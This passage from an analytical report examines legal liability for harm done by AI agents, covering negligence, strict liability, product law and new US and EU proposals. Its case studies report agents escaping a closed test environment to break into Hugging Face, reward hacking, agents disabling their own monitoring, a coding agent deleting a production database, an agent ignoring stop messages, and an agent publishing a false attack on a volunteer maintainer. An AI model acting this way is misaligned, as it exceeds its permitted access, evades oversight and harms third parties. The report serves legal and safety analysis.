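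Courts rarely do this arithmetic, and for an AI agent they often couldn't, because nobody has good figures for P when the agent is new and a developer's update can change P suddenly. Judges usually look at what careful businesses do, but there is little settled practice yet. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, in an analysis summarised in PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026), warns that what counts as reasonable care today may look like negligence once standards harden.

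A claimant may also struggle to establish a duty of care, because many legal systems are reluctant to make people pay for purely financial losses they carelessly cause to strangers. Moffatt was Air Canada's customer, but someone whose rent goes unpaid because another company's agent crashed a bank's systems may have no claim.

Choosing to deploy an agent can create a duty of care, but a person breaches that duty only by being careless, for example by failing to use an off-switch or failing to provide one that works.

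### Treating the agent as an employee

An employer is liable for a wrong that an employee commits in the course of the job, even if the employer trained and supervised the employee perfectly. This rule, called vicarious liability, is the closest existing law comes to the strong reading of the deployment argument. Courts also apply it to some people who aren't employees but act for somebody else, whom lawyers call agents.

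Schneier wants the law to treat AI agents the same way. He argues that if a company pays for its human writers' errors but not for the same errors by an AI, the law rewards it for replacing the writers. This is a good argument about incentives, but vicarious liability requires the employee to have done something wrongful. If a careful delivery driver skids on ice that nobody could have seen, the driver has done nothing wrong and the employer owes nothing. An AI agent currently has no legal duties to breach, so strictly speaking it can't commit the wrong that vicarious liability requires.

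LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* compares two solutions. A court could ask whether a human who did the same things would have acted illegally, or the law could give AI agents duties of their own. The article argues for giving agents duties, mainly because they may act so differently from people that judges and jurors would struggle with the comparison. For instance, it is hard to imagine what a careful person would do if they could read 10,000 emails in a minute. Still, agents mostly do ordinary things for businesses, such as quoting prices and sending invoices, and for those tasks the comparison with a human is easy and much less disruptive than creating new duties.

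An American court has let discrimination claims go ahead against Workday, whose software screens job applicants, on the theory that employers had used the company as their agent. The defendant is the company, although PYMNTS describes the screening tool as the agent. Since a company can commit a legal wrong, the case does not settle whether software can commit one.

Vicarious liability comes from the relationship between the two parties. Judges consider how far one party can direct the other's work when they decide whether the relationship is employment. But if it is, the employer is liable even for acts it could not have stopped.

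### Entrustment and supervision

Someone who lends a car to an obviously drunk friend can be liable for negligent entrustment if the friend crashes. The lender must have known, or had reason to know, that the friend was likely to drive dangerously. A company does something similar if it gives an AI agent access to its bank account after the agent has paid the same invoice twice. A court would probably call this ordinary negligence, since entrustment normally means handing a thing to a person. The doctrine fits better when a company hands a powerful agent to an employee it knows can't supervise it. Either way, the company's liability would come from choosing to deploy the agent despite a warning that this was dangerous.

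The off-switch matters most to negligent supervision. The Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American common law, covers some cases where employees use the employer's premises or equipment to do harm outside their job. The employer must restrain them if it knows it can, and knows or should know that it needs to and has an opportunity. These conditions are close to the tests for an effective off-switch. A supervisor who watches an agent email one customer's medical records to another, and lets it carry on, would fall short of this standard.

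Many American courts also require the employee to have committed a wrong, which brings back the difficulty with vicarious liability. A court could avoid this difficulty by treating the agent as equipment. A factory owner who sees a machine crushing someone's hand has to stop it, and that duty doesn't depend on the machine having committed a wrong.

### Tigers, cattle and dynamite

The law has long had rules for harm done by animals, which move by themselves and can't be at fault. In most American states, the keeper of a tiger that mauls a visitor is strictly liable, meaning he must pay even if he wasn't careless. Under the traditional common-law rule, a dog's owner is strictly liable only if he had reason to know the dog was unusually dangerous. In many places, a farmer is strictly liable for the damage his cattle do when they stray into a neighbour's field.

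An agent that enters another company's computer system is a lot like a cow that wanders into a neighbour's cornfield. The farmer chose to keep cattle and profits from them, while the neighbour did nothing. Permission to enter also has to come from the owner of the field. In March 2026, according to PYMNTS, a federal court temporarily barred Perplexity's shopping agent from customers' Amazon accounts because Amazon had not authorised the access, even though the customers had told the agent to log in. The case is on appeal.

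The rule for dogs would favor deployers, since it would excuse them until their agent first misbehaved. But thousands of companies may be running the same agent, and once one of them publishes an account of its misbehavior, the others have reason to know of the risk. Liability for all these animals rests mainly on the choice to keep one, and for dogs it also depends on the owner's knowledge. A dog owner who is too far away to call the dog off is still liable.

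Strict liability also covers abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite. Under the current Restatement, the activity must pose a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use. Using an AI agent to handle a shop's refunds meets neither requirement.

Training the most powerful models is a more plausible candidate. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group concerned with advanced AI, would make developers pay for catastrophic harm "without regard to fault, defect, or compliance with industry practice". It replaces the criterion of whether an activity is in common use with whether a few companies carry it out for profit. This change is clever because building the largest models is uncommon, even though using AI is now common. The group's summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable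 for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), gives the example of a model that helps someone develop a bioweapon.

The bill declares that every catastrophic harm caused by an AI model is a consequence of decisions by the people who designed, trained and released it. This applies the weak reading of the deployment argument to developers. The claim is true, but it would also be true of a developer who had taken every known precaution. The better argument for the bill is that a company that imposes a catastrophic risk on strangers for profit should cover the losses.

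### When the agent is a product

The maker of a defective product is generally liable to the people it injures, even if they can't prove carelessness. The defect may be in the product's construction, design, or warnings. For design defects, many American courts require the claimant to identify a reasonable alternative design that would have prevented the harm, so the claimant must still prove much of what a negligence claim requires.

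In another briefing, the Future of Life Institute (2026) complains that American courts are unsure whether an AI model is a product. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* describes a trend towards treating it as one. It cites Garcia v. Character.AI, in which a judge let a product liability claim over a teenager's suicide go ahead against a chatbot's developer. It also notes that a system which keeps learning has no fixed design to judge. A court could judge the version running when the harm occurred. It is harder to identify the defect in an agent that makes a bad mistake once in 10,000 tasks when every rival agent makes them just as often.

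Developers often use contracts to shift liability to deployers, who can't fix the model. Frankfurt Kurnit points out that such a contract doesn't bind consumers or regulators, so it determines which company pays but doesn't affect the victim's claim. The National Law Review explains that the AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill, would define AI systems as products and give claimants four legal theories for suing developers. According to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, the bill would also make contract terms unenforceable if they unreasonably limit liability.

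Product liability falls on makers and sellers, so it usually does not cover a shop that only deploys an agent. The off-switch matters here as a design feature, because an agent sold without any working way to stop it might well be defective, regardless of who was watching it.

### New rules in California and Europe

Since 1 January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has blocked the argument that Rivers found in Air Canada's defence. In a lawsuit over harm from AI, a defendant who developed, modified or used the AI may not plead that it "autonomously caused the harm". The statute creates no new right to sue. Humanoid Liability, a legal website, lists what defendants can still argue:

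- The AI didn't cause the injury.
- The harm wasn't foreseeable.
- The claimant was partly at fault.
- The defendant took ordinary care.

This is a sensible line to draw. A deployer can't escape liability by saying that the agent made its own choice, which was roughly Sparrow's reason for excusing the commander of his imaginary aircraft, but it can still argue that no careful person would have expected that choice. The two defences will often rest on the same facts, so judges will have to stop defendants from relabelling the first as the second. A deployer that says "nobody could predict what it would do" is offering the first defence, unless it can show that it looked for the danger and had good reason to think the agent safe.

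The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, expressly counts software, including AI, as a product. In deciding whether a product is defective, a court must consider its ability to "continue to learn or acquire new features" after release. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively hard to prove, the court can presume one, provided the claimant shows that it is likely. A manufacturer also stays liable for defects that arise after the sale while the product remains under its control, for example because it supplies the updates. Continuing control over a product therefore extends the manufacturer's liability, although liability still requires a defect.

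The directive has large gaps for AI agents. It compensates individuals for death, injury, damaged property and lost personal data, but it doesn't cover businesses or people who have only lost money, so Moffatt would have got nothing. Deployers are liable under it mainly if they substantially modify the product. Unless a country opts out, a manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, so even this strict liability depends partly on what was foreseeable.

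A second European law, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people sue deployers. The European Commission's 2022 proposal kept the requirement of fault, but if a deployer had broken certain duties of care, courts could have presumed that the breach caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Claims against careless deployers therefore still depend on each member state's national law.

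### Two American proposals

In the United States, the Trump administration also prefers lawsuits to new regulation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best way to guarantee safety is to make creators "liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). But law professor Gabriel Weil warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human "and yet no one could be liable under current law". Two proposals from October 2026 would fill that gap in different ways.

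Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, propose an AI Agent Accountability Act, which is limited to hacking. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reported that Hawley planned to make AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. According to a Taiwanese news report, 葉's *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (2026), a developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place when it knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. The bill carries criminal as well as civil penalties.

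Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has proposed the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, which would make developers pay for harm their agents cause even if the developers took reasonable care. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the act would make it easier for third parties to sue.

Neither proposal is law. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, writes that the senators have introduced their bill, but Hawley only announced it in his press release of 1 October (Targeted News Service). Trahan describes hers in a press release (Targeted News Service) as a discussion draft, which is a text for comment and not yet a bill. Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

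To compare the rules, suppose a furniture shop rents the email agent from the earlier example, which used a login it found in an old message. The agent deletes other customers' bookings from a haulier's system, which costs the haulier $40,000.

| Rule | Does the shop pay? | Does the developer pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | If it should have expected this and could easily have kept passwords away from the agent | If careful testing would have revealed the danger, and the court finds a duty to the haulier |
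| Vicarious liability, if courts extend it to AI | Yes, if the same act by an employee would be a wrong done for the job | No |
| EU directive | No | No, because the haulier is a business |
| Hawley–Murphy | If it deployed the agent recklessly | If it should have known the agent could hack and set no reasonable limits |
| Trahan | The draft is aimed at developers | Yes, even if it was careful |

Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) calls the choice between strict liability and reasonable precautions a core dispute. Paul Ohm, the law professor who doubted that hacking law fits AI agents, urged the senators to adopt strict liability for developers. An economic argument that Steven Shavell made in 1980 supports him. Under a negligence rule, people who take reasonable care can ignore the remaining accidents when they decide how much of a risky activity to carry on.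 The careful airline in the earlier example leaves its customers with $12,000 of losses a year, which it would have a financial reason to count under strict liability but not under negligence.

The best objection to Trahan's approach is that the developer may be the wrong party to hold liable. If the furniture shop kept all its passwords in one mailbox and gave the agent full access to it, the shop could have prevented the break-in far more cheaply than the developer. The objection is stronger for open models, because anyone can download one, customise it and run it where the developer can't see it. A good strict liability rule would let the developer recover from a careless deployer. The objection is therefore a reason to divide the loss sensibly between developer and deployer, but the haulier should still be compensated.

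AEI's *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes* objects to special rules for AI in general. It argues that the law already has principles for dealing with harms such as discrimination, whatever their source, and that Europe's approach wrongly treats the tool as suspect. This argument works when a person or company has committed an ordinary wrong using AI, as in Moffatt's case. It doesn't help the haulier if the shop and the developer were both careful, because most of those principles require someone to have done wrong. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, December 2026) still found essential gaps in liability, especially for developers.

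### Paying without blame

Economists of law, like Shavell, treat damages mainly as a price that makes people take the cost of accidents into account. The legal theorists John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky argue instead that tort law, which covers most of these claims, is about wrongs, and that damages let a victim hold the wrongdoer to account. On their view, when the tribunal awarded Moffatt $650.88, it was finding that Air Canada had mistreated a customer as well as giving him a refund.

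Goldberg and Zipursky are right about much of negligence, where a court has to find that somebody fell below a standard. But the standard is external and doesn't depend on the person's own judgment. In an English case of 1837, a farmer named Menlove built a haystack that caught fire and burned down his neighbour's cottages. His lawyers said he had acted to the best of his own judgment, but the court held that this wasn't enough because the law required the caution of an ordinary prudent person. Menlove had been warned of the fire risk and said he would chance it, so he deserved blame anyway. But a small shopkeeper who honestly tries to configure an agent and isn't up to it may be just as liable and hardly blameworthy.

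Strict liability does not depend on fault. In November 1905, a violent storm struck while a steamship was unloading at a dock in Duluth, Minnesota. The crew kept the ship tied up, replacing the ropes as they wore through, and the waves threw it against the dock, which suffered $500 of damage. Minnesota's Supreme Court held in 1910 that the crew had acted prudently, but that the ship's owner had to pay because it had saved its ship at the dock owner's expense.

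Many deployers will be in the shipowner's position. They will have been right to use the agent and will have used it carefully, but it will still be fair to make them pay, because they benefited while somebody else bore the loss. It is a mistake to conclude from the payment that the deployer must have done something wrong, or for a deployer to refuse to pay because it did nothing wrong.

Being liable to pay is also different from having to explain what happened. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay Moffatt $812.02 even though the airline never explained what kind of chatbot it had put on its website.

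## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face intrusion of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI explained a great deal about what its staff knew before the intrusion and what they did about it in a technical report dated 26 August, whereas Air Canada explained almost nothing about its chatbot. OpenAI had both built and deployed the agents, so unlike the furniture shop, it had no separate developer to blame. The case is mainly about blameworthiness and criminal liability.

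### A test of hacking skill

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent had to find and exploit a flaw in a piece of software. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, in a closed environment without internet access. It had turned off some of its usual safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full abilities. Many agents got stuck. They used a shared server as a message board, got onto the internet, and looked for the answers at Hugging Face, though nobody at OpenAI had told them to go there.

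Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports figures from Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents. Roughly 1,200 joined the message board, and about 700 took part in the intrusion. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained some internal data.

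| Date (2026) | What happened | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents going online without permission | The leaders of the July response were still unaware of the message board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents taking the ExploitGym test | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
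| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashed the shared server, and responders found that someone had gained an administrator's control of it | They took the server offline, and later rebuilt it and blocked the weaknesses they had found |
| 7 July | | They restarted the tests |
| 8 July | Agents got back onto the internet and set up a new message board | Nobody stopped them |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nobody stopped them |
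| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a breach | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was safe |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led responders to Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | They stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

### Thirteen hours and six weeks

The agents gained administrator access to several groups of machines less than 13 hours after taking over their first Hugging Face server. A human on the loop could hardly have kept up. Painter counted more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board. Spending ten seconds on each would take about 194 hours, or nearly five working weeks.

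But OpenAI could have halted the whole test at any point in the weeks before the intrusion, without knowing what any particular agent was about to do. The intrusion began two weeks after the June alert and about six weeks after the internal team first saw agents going online. The deployment argument works much better on this longer timescale, because OpenAI could reconsider its choice every day that the test ran.

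A halt alone might not have prevented the intrusion. The same model would have behaved the same way in later tests, and when OpenAI took the shared server down on 5 July, agents were back online by the 8th. A halt would have prevented the intrusion if OpenAI had used the time to find out why its agents were behaving this way, or to build a test environment that could contain them.

### The switch, the knowledge or the judgment

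OpenAI's off-switch passes most of the five tests. OpenAI stopped the active tests shortly after investigating the alert of 19 July, so the switch worked. Stopping everything was slow, and staff were still finding and shutting down a related version of the main model on 29 July, but the two weeks' warning makes up for that. Stopping was also safer than it was for Knight, because halting a test mostly just delays work. It is less clear who had the authority to stop a run. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules about who can do so and who can approve a restart, which suggests that staff lacked such rules in June.

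Knowledge was a bigger problem, because it was divided among different people. One team knew that agents were going online. The responders of 27 June knew that agents were using the message board to move through the network. The leaders of the July response knew that someone had taken control of the server. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account that appeared with the technical report, they didn't know about the message board or understand its significance.

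That partly excuses those leaders, but not the company, because a company decides how warnings get from one team to another. Under Article 28, commanders are expected to find out what their troops are doing, so an army that passed its reports around this badly would have little excuse.

The on-call staff should have paused the agents, which were probing OpenAI's own network instead of the software in their tasks. The closed environment was there to prevent that, and a pause would have caused little disruption. Still, the mistake was understandable. The agents were taking a hacking test, so when a tool reported something that looked like hacking, the staff could have thought the test was going as planned. People on a shift make this sort of mistake, and a clear rule would probably have prevented it.

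The decision to restart on 7 July is harder to defend. Responders had treated the takeover of the server as a break-in, so they blocked the way in and carried on. The judges in Bemba's case allowed a commander to choose a narrow measure if he could reasonably expect it to work. OpenAI had much less reason to expect its fix to work, because its agents had just found a weakness nobody knew about and it was about to have them look for more. A careful deployer would at least have watched the restarted test closely. OpenAI's agents were online again just after midnight on 8 July, and the test ran for another 11 days before an alert stopped it.

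So the failure was mostly one of judgment, made worse by scattered knowledge, and had very little to do with OpenAI's ability to switch the agents off. This weakens any claim that OpenAI was not at fault. OpenAI describes the incident as "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", which sounds like the "perfect storm" that helped B2C2 win in Singapore. But the events in that case began with another company's mistake, whereas OpenAI only had to predict that its agents would do roughly what they had done the week before. Whoever approved the restart knowing about the takeover is open to blame for the intrusion, though neither of OpenAI's accounts names that person.

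### Hindsight

In its technical report, OpenAI writes that with hindsight some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in its shorter account it writes that they "should have". *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, rightly calls the difference important. By writing "should have", OpenAI admits that it fell below a standard, which is much closer to admitting fault than "could have", where it admits only that it had control.

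The argument that the danger was clear only in hindsight deserves some weight, as it did in the Patriot director's case. But OpenAI had weeks to work out what was happening, while the director had only seconds. Its staff also needed only to foresee that agents which had already got out of their test environment might do so again and harm someone outside it, not that they would attack Hugging Face in particular.

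### What the training rewarded

OpenAI's explanation of the agents' behaviour starts with reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in a way that its trainers didn't intend. During training, OpenAI asked one agent to recreate a piece of software without looking at the original. The agent gained access to the original and copied it. The grading system rewarded it, so the training made such behaviour more likely. OpenAI later reviewed the model's training and found that this kind of cheating had become more common as training went on.

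Nobody chose to teach the agents to break into other companies, and Matthias would say that they are an example of a learning machine without a manual. But OpenAI chose what to reward, and it knew the general problem well, having studied reward hacking for about a decade. It apparently didn't know how much worse the problem had become in this model until a review after the intrusion.

The test encouraged cheating. ExploitGym's creators had said that some of its tasks might be impossible, and no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent, then gave it a great deal of time to work on problems that it perhaps couldn't solve honestly. Some agents had already found the answer they needed but wrongly believed that the grader would require more, so they kept attacking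 Hugging Face for days without improving their scores.

OpenAI could have taken an easy precaution. It already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting. They ran on many of its training runs and on most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The monitors it had in July would probably have done less well, since OpenAI has improved them with this incident in mind. Still, turning off safeguards to measure a model's full abilities is no reason to stop monitoring it, since a monitor that only reads the reasoning needn't affect the score.

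For the most severe alerts, responders must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is a real improvement on 27 June, when the test continued because nobody was convinced that it had to stop. OpenAI is also working on software to end a test if nobody answers the alert. Agents have sometimes weakened the monitoring that an off-switch depends on, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

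### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent also breached an Australian government portal for Medicare data. Medicare is the country's public health insurance scheme. The government didn't learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

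By September, no off-switch could have undone what had happened in June, but an earlier warning would have let the government check what the agent had reached and fix the weakness. Whether OpenAI is to blame for the delay depends on when its staff found out. If they knew for weeks and said nothing, they failed in something like a commander's duty to act when he hears of a massacre the next morning. If they didn't know, their blame depends on whether they should have been checking what their agents had done. Hugging Face was better placed than the government because it had found its own breach before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved.

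On 9 October, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and repair any harm, and warned that it would not tolerate "delayed notification", Stanciuc reports.

### A crime that nobody intended

At a Senate hearing on 30 September, the law professor Paul Ohm suggested replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in any of the long reports on what happened at OpenAI. The result, he said, "would read like a criminal indictment" and include a confession. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, agrees that a human who did the same things would almost certainly face charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

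But the swap also adds a person with a guilty mind, which the real case lacks. The Act's main offences require intentional access to a computer without authorisation. Justice Department policy requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. One part of the Act covers reckless damage, but only if the access itself was intentional.

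The agents came closer to this state of mind than anyone at OpenAI did. One reasoned that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and "could be risky", and others refused to take part because they judged it unethical. Yet a court can't convict an AI agent. American courts can convict a company for crimes its employees commit on the job for its benefit. But Tech Policy Press' *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* points out that this requires a human with a guilty mind, and that an AI is not an employee. Human Rights Watch found the same obstacle with autonomous weapons.

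That leaves OpenAI's staff. Suppose that a single manager approved the restart on 7 July. What she deserves, and what a prosecutor could do about it, would depend on what she knew:

| What the manager knew | To blame for the intrusion? | Guilty of hacking? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the earlier trouble, and she had no reason to ask | No | No |
| Too little, because she didn't ask when she should have | Yes | No |
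| That agents might well break into another company, and she took the risk | Yes, and more so | Probably not |
| That they were practically certain to | Yes | Possibly |
| That they would, and she wanted them to | Yes | Yes |

The evidence OpenAI has published fits the second row best, and perhaps the third. In both rows, someone is to blame but the hacking law doesn't cover them.

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, thinks a criminal case would be unlikely to succeed. According to Tech Policy Lab's *Legal gray area surrounds AI models launching cyberattacks, Co-Director says* (2026), he said a company would have to be "at least reckless", which he explained as going ahead despite being substantially certain that the crime would occur. This is a demanding definition of recklessness, closer to the table's fourth row than its third. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a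 cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, told Johnson that he wouldn't consider a charge under the Act as it stands.

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who works on AI governance, is less sure that companies are safe. He argues that only the first company whose agents did this could say it didn't know they could, and that by the third or fourth time the conduct is at least "knowing". He is right about blame, and his argument applies to OpenAI's own history in May and June as well as to other companies' incidents. The argument is weaker when applied to the Act, because a company can know that agents sometimes break into computers without intending them to, just as the commander who ordered 2,000 attacks didn't intend to hit an ambulance.

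A prosecutor might try to treat OpenAI as knowing everything its employees knew between them. A federal appeals court accepted this approach in 1987, when it upheld the Bank of New England's conviction for failing to report large cash withdrawals. The approach would fit OpenAI's case, because the team in late May, the on-call staff and the leaders in July each knew some of the relevant facts. But combining employees' knowledge can't create an intention that none of them had. It would help the prosecutor much more under a law against reckless deployment, like the one Senators Hawley and Murphy propose.

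Such a law would be fairer than stretching the idea of intent. Drunk driving is a crime even though the driver doesn't mean to hit anybody, because he has no right to put other people's lives at such risk. A deployer who sees its agents break out and runs them again without proper precautions takes a comparable risk with other people's computers. The law would also not punish careful deployers.

### Whether existing law is enough

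Gabriel Weil's warning that no one could be liable under current law is most convincing when both the developer and the deployer were careful. He has argued for strict liability because he classes developing the most advanced AI with keeping wild animals. If OpenAI had investigated properly in June and its agents had still broken out in a way nobody could have expected, Hugging Face might have had no claim without strict liability.

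Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, hold that existing liability law works better than new rules. President Trump has also said that the government can use existing laws against AI companies. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) likewise advised companies in July that, under existing law, an agent that goes rogue could expose them to criminal as well as civil liability.

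For civil claims, this view is at least half right. OpenAI had repeated warnings, the type of harm was foreseeable, and closer monitoring would have cost it little, so negligence would be easy to argue. If Hugging Face's losses were purely financial, it would be harder to show that OpenAI owed it a duty of care. Roll Call reports that Ohm himself told the senators that the common law is "flexible and adaptable", and that he listed negligence, product liability and the laws against unfair and deceptive practices as possible routes. He would still prefer a clear statute to years of confusing case law.

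According to Liu, Ohm urged lawmakers to consider strict liability for agents that cause physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. The break-in at Hugging Face caused none of these, unless a court took a very broad view of infrastructure. Under his proposal, a company in Hugging Face's position would still have to prove that OpenAI had been careless, or settle in private.

### The investigations

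The FTC can sue companies for unfair or deceptive practices without proving intent, and has used this power against firms that failed to take reasonable care of consumers' data. According to the Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers*, a senior FTC official said on 30 September that the agency planned to issue formal demands for information and to compel testimony from executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, and at METR. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, who compared agents to a hammer, has suggested that developers should be liable when agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests end up hacking somebody. That description fits OpenAI's case a little better than the hammer comparison, because OpenAI did tell its agents to hack, though not to hack Hugging Face.

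Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, had already sent OpenAI a subpoena in late August as part of an investigation into the intrusion, and other state attorneys general asked the company to preserve its documents (Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*). The states are relying on their consumer protection laws. Some observers think these laws fit the incident poorly, because it happened in an internal test and the main model wasn't for sale (MLex, 2026). The objection has some force, but a state can use its investigation to learn what happened even if it never brings a case.

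On 29 September a private group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. It wants a court to forbid OpenAI and its agents to enter other people's systems without permission, and is not asking for damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

The subpoena and the FTC's demands matter for answerability because OpenAI has so far chosen what to explain. Its technical report is far more candid than anything the Army published about Patriot, and the company paid outside experts to check the main findings. But on 2 September, the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling the company's answers to a congressman's questions insufficient and complaining that it had not released its logs. Altman declined to appear at the Senate hearing, and OpenAI says it received the invitation only five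 days before. The company says it is still reviewing how its staff handled the early warnings, and it has not yet publicly explained why they let the test continue on 27 June.

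## Ordinary users whose AI agents did harm

Most people who deploy an AI agent don't have the security staff, monitoring tools or weeks of warnings that OpenAI had. The users in three 2026 incidents were a small software firm, an anonymous hobbyist and a woman tidying her inbox. All three had chosen to run an agent and had some way of stopping it. These cases are mainly about blameworthiness and answerability, though users also take on liability when they accept a vendor's terms.

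### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings and payments. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's production database, the live one that held its customers' records. The founder, Jer Crane, published his account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in a staging environment, where programmers try out changes, when it hit a login problem.

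The agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It found a credential in an unrelated file and sent Railway a single command. The deletion took nine seconds. Railway stored backups on the same volume as the live data, so the command deleted both. The newest backup PocketOS could still use was three months old.

Someone watching every step might have seen the agent searching for a credential, but once it had sent the command, no off-switch on PocketOS's side could have helped. Four parties could have prevented the loss earlier:

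| Party | What it could have done | What it could see |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, the user | Approve each command, keep the credential out of reach, or keep a backup elsewhere | Which data mattered, but not, Crane says, what the credential could do |
| Cursor, the tool vendor | Block the command or hold it for approval | The command, before it ran |
| Anthropic, the model provider | Train the model not to delete things unasked | The text the model was working on, but probably not that the volume was live |
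| Railway, the cloud host | Ask for confirmation, delay the deletion, or limit what each credential could do | A valid request to delete a volume |

Crane blamed Cursor and, even more, Railway, and put off the question of the model's responsibility. He had created the credential to manage web addresses, and says he would never have stored it if he had known it could delete volumes. Railway's chief executive replied that this "1000% shouldn't be possible". But Mahmoud Abdelwahab wrote on Railway's blog that the system had worked as it always had. Railway carried out deletion commands from other software immediately, but gave customers who deleted a volume through its website 48 hours to undo it. Railway recovered the data and extended the 48-hour window to deletions by other software. *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*, in Tom's Hardware, reads Railway's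 explanation as admitting some fault.

That delay would have given Crane an effective off-switch, since he was complaining to Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. Railway also had reason to add the delay sooner. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's help forum, a customer asked for help recovering a volume deleted on 13 April, eleven days before Crane's. A Railway employee answered that the deletion command was immediate and permanent, as the documentation said.

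The documentation also counts against Crane, because it said that wiping a volume deletes its backups. His customers couldn't work without this data, so he should have found out where the backups were.

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, and it listed the rules it had broken, which he calls a confession. The list is weak evidence of what went wrong, because a model can write a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. The list also could not settle what PocketOS owed its customers. Crane had to answer to them himself, and he spent the Saturday helping them rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

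### A stop message is not a switch

Summer Yue, a director at Meta who works on AI, had more warning than Crane. She was using OpenClaw, a free program that lets a language model use a person's email, files and messaging apps. Willison (2026) quotes her account from 23 February. She had told the agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she said so. This had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software shortens the record of earlier messages to make room for new ones, and her instruction to wait was lost.

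Yue saw on her phone that the agent was clearing out her inbox. Between 6.00 and 6.03 p.m. she sent four messages, starting with a question about what it was doing and ending with "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent kept issuing commands to clear the inbox. She had to run to her computer, and IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her as saying she couldn't stop the agent until she "killed all the processes".

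Yue had the authority to stop her agent, a good reason to do so, and no reason to think that stopping it was dangerous. But the control on her phone didn't work, and she couldn't reach the one that did while the agent was clearing her inbox. A message that says "stop" is only another instruction, and the agent had already lost an earlier instruction. Yue owes hardly anyone an explanation because the emails were her own, but if the agent had been deleting a company's orders, the company's customers would have wanted one.

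### The attack on a Matplotlib volunteer

Matplotlib is a free software library for drawing charts that volunteers help maintain. In February 2026 an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a small change to make it run faster. Scott Shambaugh, who describes the incident in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, rejected the change. Matplotlib requires a human in the loop for new code, and the volunteers had set this task aside for beginners. The agent replied with a link to a 1,100-word blog post it had written about him, which included invented facts and, Willison says, accused him of prejudice. About a quarter of the online comments that Shambaugh saw took the agent's side.

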